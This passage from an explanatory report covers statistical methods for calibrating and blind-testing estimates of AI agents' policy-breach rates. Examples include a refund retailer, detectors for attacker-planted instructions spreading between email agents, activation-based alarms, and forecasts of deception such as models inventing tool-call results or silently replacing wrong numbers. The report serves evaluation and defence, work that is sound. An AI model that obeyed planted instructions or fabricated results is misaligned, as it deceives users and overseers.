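The formula applies to new outcomes of the same episodes, but future episodes also differ in what customers ask. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, under their assumptions, this difference never reduces the expected error of ordinary linear regression. The formula therefore gives a minimum for the optimism, although methods that shrink their estimates heavily can be exceptions. *Estimating prediction error for complex samples* (2017) presents Efron's more general theorem, which covers not only squared error but also other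 measures such as the deviance, a common measure of fit for models of yes-or-no outcomes.

### Choosing the best of several results

Selection can bias a breach rate even if nobody fits a parameter. Suppose the retailer tries 20 configurations of its agent, each on 1,000 different episodes. Every configuration has a true breach rate of 1%, and breaches are independent. The observed rates differ by chance, and the lowest of them averages about 0.46%. A retailer that reports the winner's score will therefore understate its breach rate by more than half. The bias grows with the number of configurations:

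| Configurations tried | Average lowest observed rate | Chance that the winner's 95% interval lies entirely below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.46% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.31% | 64% |

The last column uses the exact interval for a binomial count, which is valid for a configuration chosen in advance but not for one chosen because of its low count. A tester looking for the worst of the 20 configurations, rather than the best, would overestimate its failure rate, finding 1.63% on average. More episodes reduce the bias. With 10,000 per configuration, the lowest of the 20 rates would average about 0.82%.

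Configurations usually do differ in reality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the average overstatement for normally distributed results:

$$(1-h^2)\,s\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured results, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.87 for 20. In the retailer's example, $h^2$ is zero and $s$ is 0.31 percentage points, so the formula gives an overstatement of 0.59 points and a lowest rate of 0.41%. The exact lowest rate is 0.46%, and the formula differs because such small counts do not quite follow a normal distribution. If half of the variance came from real differences, about half of the winner's lead over the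 average would be real.

Correcting each candidate's score separately does not remove this bias. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, consider error estimates $\hat e_1,\dots,\hat e_K$ that somebody has already corrected for fitting, so that each is right on average. The lowest is still too low on average, because

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\min_k \hat e_k\right]\le\min_k \mathrm{E}\left[\hat e_k\right].$$

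Hu and Tang measured the effect in programs that improve themselves. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test questions. They also scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions. In a study whose hypotheses they wrote down beforehand, the program's final score on the test questions was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its held-out accuracy with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256.

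Some of the reported progress was not real. In a smaller experiment that started from good instructions, programs with 16 test questions reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error was still as large as a typical gain, so a small sample of unused questions can remove the bias but leave substantial chance error.

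These experiments measured accuracy on questions, not agents' breach rates, but a retailer would have the same problem if it kept rewriting its agent's instructions and replaying the same month of refund requests to test each version.

### Leakage through shared customers and incidents

Dividing the data into a calibration part and a test part helps only if there is no leakage, meaning that no information about the test data has reached the calibration data. Suppose the retailer assigns refund episodes to the two parts at random, so that many customers have episodes in both. With the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, a customer with one breach has a 10.5% chance of a breach in another episode. If a detector only memorised the names of customers with breaches in the calibration part, the test episodes it flagged would therefore contain breaches at many times the overall rate of 0.6%, but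 it would flag no episodes from new customers.

Repeated incidents have the same effect. If a software fault causes 50 wrongful refunds in one afternoon, a random split puts about 25 of them in each part. A rule written to catch the first 25 will also catch the rest, but this is weak evidence that it would catch the next fault. The episodes need not be exact copies. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes a set of questions about scientists in which a random split puts different questions about the same person in both parts. No question appears twice, but the two parts share facts and wording.

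Leakage can produce an apparent improvement where none exists. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether an agent's failures become easier to predict with information about which earlier results each step relied on. On 600 runs of a coding agent, this information raised the AUROC by 0.085 compared with a prediction from run size alone. However, the dataset contains repeated runs of the same tasks, and a random split can put runs of one task on both sides of the split. When Zhao kept all runs of each task on the same side, the gain of 0.085 became a loss of 0.011. In a dataset of customer-service runs, the same change reduced the gain from 0.046 to 0.028.

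Test results can still be too optimistic if the test data is not fully separated from the training data. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) tried to predict which of 32.5 million lines of code from 120 software projects developers would later remove. An early model reached an AUROC of 0.92, which Gurov did not believe. Developers often add and delete many lines together, and lines from the same batch of changes had ended up in both the training and the test data. Splitting the data by file still gave an inflated score of 0.71 for ranking lines within a project, where 0.5 is chance. A stricter evaluation gave 0.61.

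The right way to split the data depends on the intended use. If most of next month's refund requests will come from existing customers, the retailer may use what it has learned about them, and a test that includes them is fair. To learn how well the detector will work on new customers, the retailer must keep each customer's episodes in either the calibration data or the test data, not both. It may also need to split by date or incident if episodes share software faults.

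### An analyst who has seen the results

People can fit an estimate to the data without any algorithm. Suppose a reviewer finds 13 breaches in 2,000 refund episodes, a rate of 0.65%, and the retailer considers this too high. An analyst rereads the 13 cases and decides that three fall under an exception in the policy, which lowers the rate to 0.50%. Each of the three decisions may be correct, but nobody reread the other 1,987 episodes, where the reviewer may have missed some breaches. The second look could therefore only remove breaches, which biases the rate downward. Rereading only the clean episodes would have the opposite effect.

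Analysts have similar freedom in choosing definitions. Gurov lists ten choices in the analysis of code that changed a conclusion or would have changed one, six of which were Gurov's own mistakes. For example, counting moved and rewritten lines as deleted would have cut the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3. The retailer must likewise decide whether a wrongful refund still counts as a breach if the agent later reverses it. Either answer can be reasonable, but the resulting rate is hard to trust if the retailer compares both rates before deciding.

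Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, openly document a revision made after a look at the results. They gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number in 15% of calls. One detector judged whether the wrong number had affected the agent's later work, and another judged whether the agent had checked the calculator by repeating the call. One of the researchers reviewed 90 of 180 runs. The review revealed that the first detector overlooked some corrections, such as those the agent made inside a longer calculation. The researchers revised this detector and compared it with the same reviews again:

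| Question | Agreement before the revision | Agreement after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run recover from the wrong number? | 14 of 14 | 19 of 19 |
| Did the wrong number matter for the answer? | 14 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Did the agent check the calculator? (detector not revised) | 67 of 81 | 67 of 81 |

Adeniji and colleagues call the revised detector's perfect agreement an upper bound, because the detector was revised using the reviewed runs. Even without that problem, 19 agreements in 19 cases would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 82%. The detector for checking is a fairer test, since nobody adjusted it to the reviews. It agreed with the reviewer in 83% of cases, but a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed in 75 of the 81 cases, or 93%. The reviewer could also see the automatic labels and often confirmed them all in one step, which favours every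 detector.

Two people who could not see the labels later judged 60 of the calculator errors. They also tested a flag, based partly on the revised detector, for agents that replace a wrong number without mentioning it. Between 75% and 87% of the cases it flagged were correct, but it caught only 50% to 71% of all such cases. Some of the misses may come from parts of the flag other than the detector, such as its list of key phrases.

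The revision probably still improved the detector. For one model, it reduced the number of errors the detector could not classify from 12 of 17 to 2 of 17. But the new detector's score is optimistic, so the researchers would need other runs to measure how much it improved.

Rewriting an AI judge's instructions is also calibration, even though no numerical setting changes. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers repeatedly revised a judge's instructions to match their own labels on 540 cases and kept another 108 labelled cases for a separate check. Such a check also loses its value if it leads to further changes. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a sample is no longer fresh for a new version of an agent if somebody used the sample's results to create that version.

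### A threshold that failed on new tasks

A poor result on new data can have causes other than overfitting. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a detector for planted instructions that spread from one email agent to the next. The detector raises an alarm if an agent's reply is too similar to the emails the agent has read. Harmless replies can be similar too, for instance when a user asks the agent to quote an email.

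Xiao collected 192 harmless replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. For each model, Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, which allows at most three false alarms on those replies. There were none for either model. Xiao then applied the thresholds to 192 new harmless replies from each model and got 15 false alarms for Luna (7.8%) and 69 for Sol (35.9%).

Choosing the threshold on the calibration data explains only a small part of this. If a new reply came at random from the same source as the first 192, its chance of being among the four highest scores of the 193 would be at most 4/193, or 2.1%, which is about four false alarms in 192 replies. But the new replies came from a different source, because Xiao had changed the wording of the requests and the format of the emails. Some of the excess for Luna could be chance, since replies to similar requests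 tend to have similar scores, but 69 false alarms point to a real effect of the new tasks. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the format.

An earlier test by Xiao had not shown this problem. Its new replies used the same three request templates as the calibration replies, and the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms. The calibrated threshold, which was stricter, also made the detector miss more harmful replies, an effect that can't be measured on harmless replies alone. Of Luna's 19 replies that passed on the planted instruction, the detector caught 11 at its standard threshold and only one at the calibrated threshold.

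### When can an operator reuse the same data?

A simple count needs no separate test set. If the retailer decides in advance what counts as a breach, draws 2,000 random episodes and counts 12 breaches, the procedure does not bias the estimate up or down. The 0.6% rate and its exact interval are valid for the log the sample came from if the labels are correct. Holding back half of the sample would only widen the interval.

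Some choices are also harmless if the uncertainty calculation allows for them from the start. For the 20 configurations, the retailer could calculate each upper bound at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. Each bound then has at most a 0.25% chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the 20 is too low is at most 5%. Since all the bounds probably hold at once, the retailer can look at every result and pick whichever configuration it likes. The higher confidence level makes the bounds looser. For a winner with 5 breaches in 1,000 episodes, the bound rises from 1.05% to about 1.5%.

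Baheri and Wei apply this principle to the filter that decides which tool calls an agent may make. They prove in a corollary that the certified limit on harm remains valid even though an algorithm chooses the filter from the same logs used to calculate the limit. The proof requires only that every confidence set in the model contain the true probabilities for its state and tool call. Whether this condition holds depends on the logs but not on the filter. When it holds, the calculated limit is at least as high as the true worst-case risk for every possible filter. The algorithm can therefore search all the filters without held-out logs and still keep the confidence at 95%.

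This again requires wider confidence sets. In the earlier refund example, the set for a tool call with 1,000 recorded uses had a radius of 0.125 because it had to hold at the same time as 19 others. On its own, it would need a radius of only 0.098. In Baheri and Wei's grid-world test, each filter and its limit came from the same log, and the true risk never exceeded the limit.

The protection extends only to choices that the calculation includes. The bound does not cover a twenty-first configuration that the retailer invents after seeing the first 20 results. Baheri and Wei's corollary also does not apply if an operator inspects the logs, notices that the states omit an important fact, and adds it, because the logs have then influenced the list of states and not just the choice of filter. Baheri and Wei recommend using one set of logs to develop the states and another to calculate the limit.

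Cross-validation is a more common compromise. The retailer could divide its log into five parts, fit the estimate on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. An episode's outcome then doesn't influence its own prediction, so the covariance in the optimism formula is zero if episodes are independent. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) shows that a correction is needed again when the training and test parts are correlated, which is another reason to keep each customer's episodes together. An extreme version leaves out one episode at a time. Rosset and Tibshirani describe its error estimate as almost unbiased but quite variable.

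If the retailer cross-validates 20 thresholds and reports the best score, the selection effect remains. To remove it, the retailer has to repeat the choice within each split and test the chosen threshold on episodes that were not used to choose it. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for language-model instructions. It freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly divides a set of test questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. This measures the performance of the selection rule rather than the score of one lucky candidate. The paper's guarantee applies only after the search for candidates has ended, and it requires test questions that the search did not use.

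An analyst's decisions are harder to repeat within each split. If the analyst added an exception to the refund rules after reading the whole log, all five parts influenced the rules, and splitting the log again won't change that. A reusable holdout limits how much each test reveals, so under strict conditions the analyst can revise the rules several times and test them on the same held-out data. Otherwise, the retailer needs episodes that the analyst has not seen.

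## How is a blind held-out validation carried out?

Unseen episodes are a fair test only if nobody can adjust the estimate, the labels or the standard for success after seeing the results. Blind validation prevents each of these adjustments in turn. Suppose the refund retailer has calibrated its estimate on the first five months of its log and predicts a breach rate of 0.5% for the sixth month, which contains about 3,300 episodes.

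### The protocol

The retailer first writes down what counts as a breach and whether it will measure the rate per turn, per session or per user. If it left the definition open, it could later settle doubtful cases in whichever way brought the count closer to the prediction. It could also choose the unit that way, since the same failures can give very different rates in different units.

Next, the retailer sets the sixth month's data aside before anyone explores it. An analyst who has read those episodes may already have used them to add an exception to the rules or a state to the model. Staff answer complaints and watch dashboards, so it is difficult to keep them from seeing a finished month's data. It is easier to make the prediction before the month begins.

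Someone other than the calibrator then labels a random 2,000 of the episodes without knowing the prediction, and withholds the labels until the test. A reviewer who knew that the retailer expected ten breaches might search less carefully after finding ten. The labels should not come from the detector that the retailer calibrated, because a detector that misses some kind of breach will miss it in both periods. The prediction and the outcome will then agree on a rate that is too low.

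Before anyone opens the labels, the calibrator freezes the predicted rate and everything that affects it, including the code, the thresholds and the instructions to any AI judge. To let outsiders check the freeze, the calibrator can publish a cryptographic hash of each file in advance and the file afterwards. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. A bug in the code might still force a change after the freeze. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a study of AI systems in a video game and a simulated conveyor, reduced this risk by running every analysis script on control cases before the results were examined.

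The calibrator also states the pass criterion in numbers, so that nobody can call a near miss a success. The criterion has to cover missing and damaged data. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the overlap between several incomplete logs to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from all of them. Theodoro planned 300 runs and required the 95% intervals to contain the true number in at least 90% of them, but set aside 23 runs because of problems with the integrity of their records. The intervals contained the true number in 269 of the other 277 (97%), which met the criterion. Counting the 23 as misses gives 269 of 300 (89.7%), just below the required 90%. Theodoro published both figures and a third that was not in the plan, 288 of 300, which includes the 20 excluded runs that had left a full record.

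The retailer then opens the labels and runs the frozen calculation once, on every episode in the plan. If it changed a setting and ran the calculation again, the second result would not be blind. Even a single run can give a good result by chance. In an earlier simulation, Theodoro fixed in advance the random seed, a number that determined which log entries disappeared. The intervals were right 94.0% of the time with that seed, but only 89.3% of the time over 30 fresh seeds, just below the 90% threshold.

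Finally, the retailer publishes every result. If it tested ten estimates and reported only the two that passed, readers could not tell whether those two had passed by chance. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, lists all its registered predictions with their outcomes, including several that failed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a failure detector for a live agent system that passed all six of its regression tests but caught none of four held-out failures. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, since a detector with a sensitivity of 50% would miss all four about 6% of the time, but omitting them would have left readers with only the perfect regression score.

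### Which episodes to hold out

The way the retailer divides its data determines what a good result means:

| Split | Held-out data | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random sample of the whole log | The estimate works for more episodes from the same customers and months |
| By customer | All episodes of some customers | It works for new customers in the same period |
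| By time | The latest episodes | It works for the next period, if that resembles the test period |
| By operator | All logs of some operators | It works for other organisations with similar agents |

A random split is the easiest test, because the two parts differ only by chance. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) set the alarm thresholds of a card-fraud detector on one random part of a large collection of transactions and tested them on 139,315 legitimate transactions from the rest. For target false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the actual rate was within 2.3% of the target, so a target of 1% could give an actual rate of 1.02%. At a target of 0.01%, the test produced only 13 false alarms, and the exact 95% interval for the rate ran from 0.005% to 0.016%. The calibration therefore worked well despite chance differences between the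 two parts, but the test doesn't show whether it would work in a later year or at another bank.

New customers are a harder test than customers whose data contributed to the calibration. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in a commercial tool that estimates how many of a company's records meet a criterion written in plain language, such as how many support chats complain about a particular problem. A fast model scores up to 1,000 records, and a table converts each score into the probability that a slower AI judge would accept the record. The researchers fitted the table to the judge's logged verdicts, much as the retailer fits its detector to labelled episodes. The tool's 90% intervals contained the true count 91.4% of the time for companies whose data had contributed to the calibration, but only 85.5% of the time for other companies.

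Time splits often show a similar gap. *Bounded Retained History in a Proxy Flow Replay* (2026) set the thresholds of several attack detectors for a false-alarm rate of 1% on earlier network traffic. Every trained detector exceeded that rate in the final segment of the recording. In the purchasing log of Pal and Bhattacharya, single-step accuracy on the latest cases was about four points below the prediction. A single held-out month can't show how much months differ, so a good result in June is only modest evidence that the estimate will hold in December.

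A split by operator needs many operators, because each one counts as a single observation of how well the estimate transfers. If an estimate succeeded for each of ten held-out operators, the 95% upper bound on the share of operators for which it fails would still be 26%.

The retailer splits its data by time, holding out the sixth month. It can also report the result separately for customers who do not appear in the first five months, although that result is less certain because it comes from fewer episodes.

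### How many episodes the test needs

With 2,000 held-out episodes, a predicted rate of 0.5% implies 10 breaches. The retailer needs a limit that an accurate prediction will seldom exceed. If it rejects the prediction at 16 or more breaches, the binomial model gives

$$P(X\ge16\mid r=0.5\%)\approx 4.8\%,\qquad P(X\ge16\mid r=1\%)\approx 84\%.$$

The retailer would wrongly reject an accurate prediction about 5% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, twice the prediction, it would notice about 84% of the time, a probability that statisticians call the power of the test. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If the true rate were 0.75%, the test would reject the prediction only 43% of the time. The power also depends strongly on the number of episodes:

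| Held-out episodes | Reject at | False rejections | Power if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 or more | 3% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 16 or more | 5% | 84% |
| 4,000 | 29 or more | 3% | 97% |

Passing this test does not prove that the rate is below 1%, because an agent with a rate of 1% would still produce 15 or fewer breaches 16% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the retailer must find 12 or fewer breaches, which would happen 79% of the time if the prediction of 0.5% were exactly right. A count of 13, 14 or 15 is consistent with the prediction but does not rule out a rate of 1%, so the retailer should plan for three verdicts, including an inconclusive one.

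The calculation treats episodes as independent, which can lead to too many rejections. With ten episodes per customer and a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example, the chance of rejecting an accurate prediction roughly doubles, to about 10%.

It also treats 0.5% as a fixed number, although the retailer estimated it from data. Suppose the estimate came from 10 breaches in 2,000 earlier episodes. The true rate could easily have been somewhat higher all along. A beta-binomial distribution allows for this by averaging the binomial probabilities over the rates that are plausible given the earlier data. It gives a 16% chance of 16 or more breaches in the next 2,000 episodes, even if nothing has changed. To keep false alarms at 5%, the retailer would have to raise the limit to 20, which would reduce the power against a rate of 1% to 53%. The limit of 16 is right for testing whether the rate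 is 0.5%, but testing whether the agent still behaves as it did before requires the limit of 20. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the same distribution to calculate a range for the rate in a future period from a separate audit sample.

### Scoring the prediction

A verdict of pass or fail hides how far off the prediction was. The simplest score is the observed rate minus the predicted rate, which an operator can convert directly into extra breaches. For rare breaches, a ratio is often more informative, because an error of 0.5 percentage points is trivial at a rate of 20% but doubles a rate of 0.5%. The ratio error treats overestimates and underestimates alike:

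$$\max\left(\frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{r_{\text{pred}}},\frac{r_{\text{pred}}}{r_{\text{obs}}}\right).$$

Neither score takes account of the amount of data. The binomial log-likelihood does, because it measures how probable the prediction made the actual count. For $K$ breaches in $N$ episodes and a predicted rate $r$, it equals

$$K\ln r+(N-K)\ln(1-r)$$

plus a constant that is the same for every prediction. The last column below shows how far the prediction of 0.5% falls short of the best possible value, which a prediction equal to the observed rate would reach:

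| Breaches in 2,000 episodes | Observed minus predicted (percentage points) | Ratio error | Log-likelihood shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.25 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 14 | +0.20 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | +0.50 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

A predicted breach rate of 0.5% implies about 10 breaches in 2,000 episodes. Counts of 5 and 20 both differ from this by a factor of two, but 20 breaches are much stronger evidence against the prediction. A rate of 1% makes a count of 20 about 49 times as probable as the predicted rate does, whereas the best-fitting rate for 5 breaches makes that count only about five times as probable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports ratio errors for its forecasts of OpenAI's models but uses the log-likelihood for its registered tests. Because a count of zero would make the ratio infinite,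 the paper replaces the observed rate $K/N$ with $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$. For no breaches in 2,000 episodes, this gives a rate of 0.025%, so a prediction of 0.5% would be wrong by a factor of 20.

A score needs a baseline for comparison. In *Bounded Retained History in a Proxy Flow Replay*, a constant prediction scored better than the trained models on two common measures of probability forecasts, even though it detected none of the attacks. A retailer could use last month's breach rate as its baseline. If the calibrated estimate predicts no better than that rate, its extra complexity has no benefit.

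If the calibrator predicts intervals, the retailer can also check their coverage, the share of intervals that contain the outcome. This takes many predictions, because each interval either contains the outcome or misses it. With a true coverage of 80%, twelve monthly intervals would all contain their outcomes about 7% of the time. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues could measure coverage well because they had 2,119 estimates from hundreds of companies.

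Their results also show that poor estimates can get a good score. Over 1.66 million records, the probabilities from their first calibration added up to 1.01 times the number of records that the judge accepted, even though the estimates added up to 2.26 times the true count for criteria that fewer than 1% of records met and were too low for very common criteria. A standard correction brought the total for a later version to within 4% of the truth, but it raised the typical error of a single estimate from 29% to 67%. A retailer should therefore choose which scores to use before the test, and check rare kinds of breach separately if it has enough of them.

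### After a miss

Suppose the sixth month's sample contains 20 breaches, so the prediction fails. The retailer should report the prediction, the count and the verdict without revising them. The test shows that the estimate was too low, but not why or how to correct it. The calibration may have been optimistic, the customers may have changed, or the new reviewer may be stricter than the old one.

The retailer can now add the sixth month to its calibration data and refit the estimate. It can then no longer use that month as a test, so it needs new episodes to validate the new estimate. At the retailer's volume, another 2,000 arrive in about 18 days.

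Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues recalibrated their tool after finding that its intervals missed too often, nearly always because the estimate was too high. They refitted the table and gave the intervals separate margins for overestimates and underestimates. Then they split the companies at random 200 times, each time fitting the table and margins on some companies and testing on others. Average coverage rose from 85.5% to 92.0%. Each split kept the fitting and test companies separate, but the researchers had compared several forms of margin on these same companies, so a test on companies that signed up later would be stronger evidence.

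### Using held-out data more than once

Repeatedly testing rules on a held-out set can make its results unreliable, even if the analyst never sees an episode. Suppose the set contains 400 episodes, half of them breaches, and the analyst submits 100 rules that label episodes by tossing a coin. For each rule, the analyst learns only whether it was right more than half the time. The analyst keeps the rules that passed, reverses the others, and combines them all by majority vote. The combined rule will be right about 65% of the time on those 400 episodes but only 50% of the time on new ones, because its labels are random.

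*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a reusable holdout that limits this leakage. The analyst may explore the calibration data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. When the analyst asks for a detector's error rate, the program calculates it on both sets. If the two rates are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the detector has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out rate with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out episodes when the difference is small, and the noise limits what they learn when it is large.

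Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions that can safely be asked of a held-out set can grow exponentially with its size, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows no faster than the square of that size. The proof requires independent episodes, so many episodes from the same customer would weaken the guarantee. The noise is also a problem for rare breaches, because an error of one percentage point hardly matters for an accuracy of 80% but is twice a breach rate of 0.5%.

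*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a simpler rule for analysts who need only one or a few confirmed results. The program returns only "pass" or "fail", and the analyst stops after the first few passes. This works because every result before the first pass is "fail", so even a long series of failures gives the analyst little information, and the analyst could in principle have listed every attempt in advance.

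Allowing for repeated attempts makes a good agent less likely to pass. Suppose the retailer replays the 2,000 held-out requests with successive versions of its agent until one passes a test for a breach rate below 1%. With a single attempt, it can accept up to 12 breaches, since an agent with a true rate of 1% would pass only about 4% of the time. To allow ten attempts and keep the total risk of passing such an agent below 5%, it must keep the risk per attempt to at most 0.5%, which lowers the limit to 9 breaches. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would then pass 46% of the time instead of 79%. An operator that collects thousands of new episodes a month will usually do better to test on those.

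### An alarm test and an exam for agents

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, came close to the full protocol but tested detectors rather than a predicted breach rate. The detectors are meant to raise an alarm when an agent is about to obey an instruction that an attacker has planted in its data. They mostly read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Gao fixed the code and thresholds, recorded their hashes and used the test set once. The test set had 1,190 planned runs, and Gao did not replace the 25 that failed to finish.

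Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm meant an alarm on any harmless attempt. If its errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless attempts would raise a false alarm in 40% of cases with ten such attempts. Using 100 calibration cases, Gao set thresholds that should have kept false alarms below 10% of cases with 95% confidence. On 75 test cases with different tasks, the false-alarm rate was between 18.7% and 20.0%. A beta-binomial calculation, which allows for the uncertainty in the threshold, gives a 0.2% probability of a rate of at least 18.7% arising by chance, so the calibration cases probably differed from the test cases. One detector ranked runs well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

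Gao also followed the plan when there were too few cases. The plan required 40 cases in which the agent obeyed, and when the test produced 38, Gao labelled the evidence insufficient and did not add two more. In a second experiment, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59, by the same calculation as for a sample without breaches. The detector therefore raised no alarms, and Gao reported this as an abstention, not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

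*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a development test and a separate exam to evaluate twelve configurations of healthcare and finance agents. The configurations differ in the underlying model and in the quality of their instructions and controls. 25 turns in the development test contributed to each configuration's readiness score. Each configuration then passed or failed based on ten exam turns with different traps. The readiness score ranked the four passing configurations above the eight failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98.

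This is weak evidence for the score, because the configurations were easy to tell apart. A rule that passes only agents with the better instructions and a mid-sized or strong model matches all twelve outcomes without any testing. The published figures also conflict. Bousetouane reports an AUROC of 0.80 for the part of the score that measures behaviour, but the detailed results imply an AUROC of 1.0, since that part is at most 52 for every configuration that failed and at least 96 for every one that passed. Bousetouane's affiliations include ProofAgent.ai, which makes the scoring software. The exam also does not estimate the breach rate in real work, because its traps are meant to provoke failures.

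### Has anyone tested a breach rate from logs in this way?

No published study appears to have calibrated a breach rate on an operator's agent logs and then tested it blind on held-out episodes, though several come close. SignalCount is in commercial use, and its developers calibrated it on logged verdicts and tested it on held-out companies. However, it counts records that meet a criterion, and its ground truth comes from an AI judge whose accuracy the researchers did not measure. Theodoro registered the analysis in advance and had an exact count of the agent's actions for comparison, but the study replays recorded sessions on a test system and estimates missing actions, not breaches.

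The Markov-chain studies predict the right kind of quantity, but from less suitable data. Pal and Bhattacharya's log does not come from agents, and they do not report fixing their predictions before seeing the outcomes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests only artificial agents and leaves real agent runs to future work because the public collections it considered lack suitable data on each step.

The refund retailer cannot tell from these results how large an error to expect in its own estimate. Coverage of the intervals in SignalCount fell by about six percentage points on new companies, and the false-alarm rate in Gao's study was almost twice its intended limit. The retailer's best evidence would be its own blind test, repeated on data from new months.

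## Can one model's logs predict the next model's failure rate?

A successful blind test is evidence about the agent the retailer already runs. If the retailer replaces the agent's language model, it has no record of the new model's work, but the old log still contains the kinds of request the new model will receive. OpenAI similarly uses old conversations to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave, a method it calls deployment simulation.

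### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message and have the unreleased model write the next response, under conditions that imitate the real product as closely as possible. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each kind on the final list, the researchers settle on the instructions for an AI grader and run it on the responses. The share it flags is the forecast. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

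Write $r(X\to Y)$ for the rate at which model $X$ misbehaves when it continues conversations from model $Y$'s log, and $r(X)$ for its rate in real use. The forecast is then

$$r(X)\approx r(X\to Y).$$

A close match between the two rates does not show that the grader's verdicts are right.

The main forecasts cover a single response rather than a whole task. The old model wrote all the earlier responses in each conversation, so the simulation cannot show how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start. In preliminary experiments on chat, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. Simulating several turns could matter more for a refund agent. A new model that checked the purchase date at the start might leave customers less room to argue later, but the old conversations would not include that check.

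### The test on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

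The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, but those for GPT-5.4 were made without seeing the outcomes. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Because the April forecasts came after the release, OpenAI could not have used them in deciding whether to release the model.

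The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The other came from OpenAI's usual safety test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Models fail this test far more often than they misbehave in ordinary use, so the researchers converted its failure rate $x$ into a real-world rate $q$ with a separate formula for each kind of content:

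$$\log q=\alpha\log x+\beta.$$

Only three earlier models were available for fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so this forecast is a weak baseline. It predicted 0.7 cases of help with non-violent crime per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 11.4.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the simpler forecasts and corrected them, although both corrections made the simulation look worse. The table gives the probability of a result at least as favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the simpler forecast, using the log-likelihood as the score:

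| Version of the forecasts | Against the previous model's rates | Against the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, blind to outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after outcomes | 0.6567 | 0.0469 |

In the final result, the simulation's forecasts narrowly beat those from the difficult prompts. If chance alone decided which forecast did better in each of the nine categories, there would be $2^9=512$ equally likely combinations of winners. Of these, 24 favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real result did, which gives a probability of 24/512, or 0.0469. Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. They found no evidence that the simulation beats the previous model's rates. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did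 not clearly beat either alternative.

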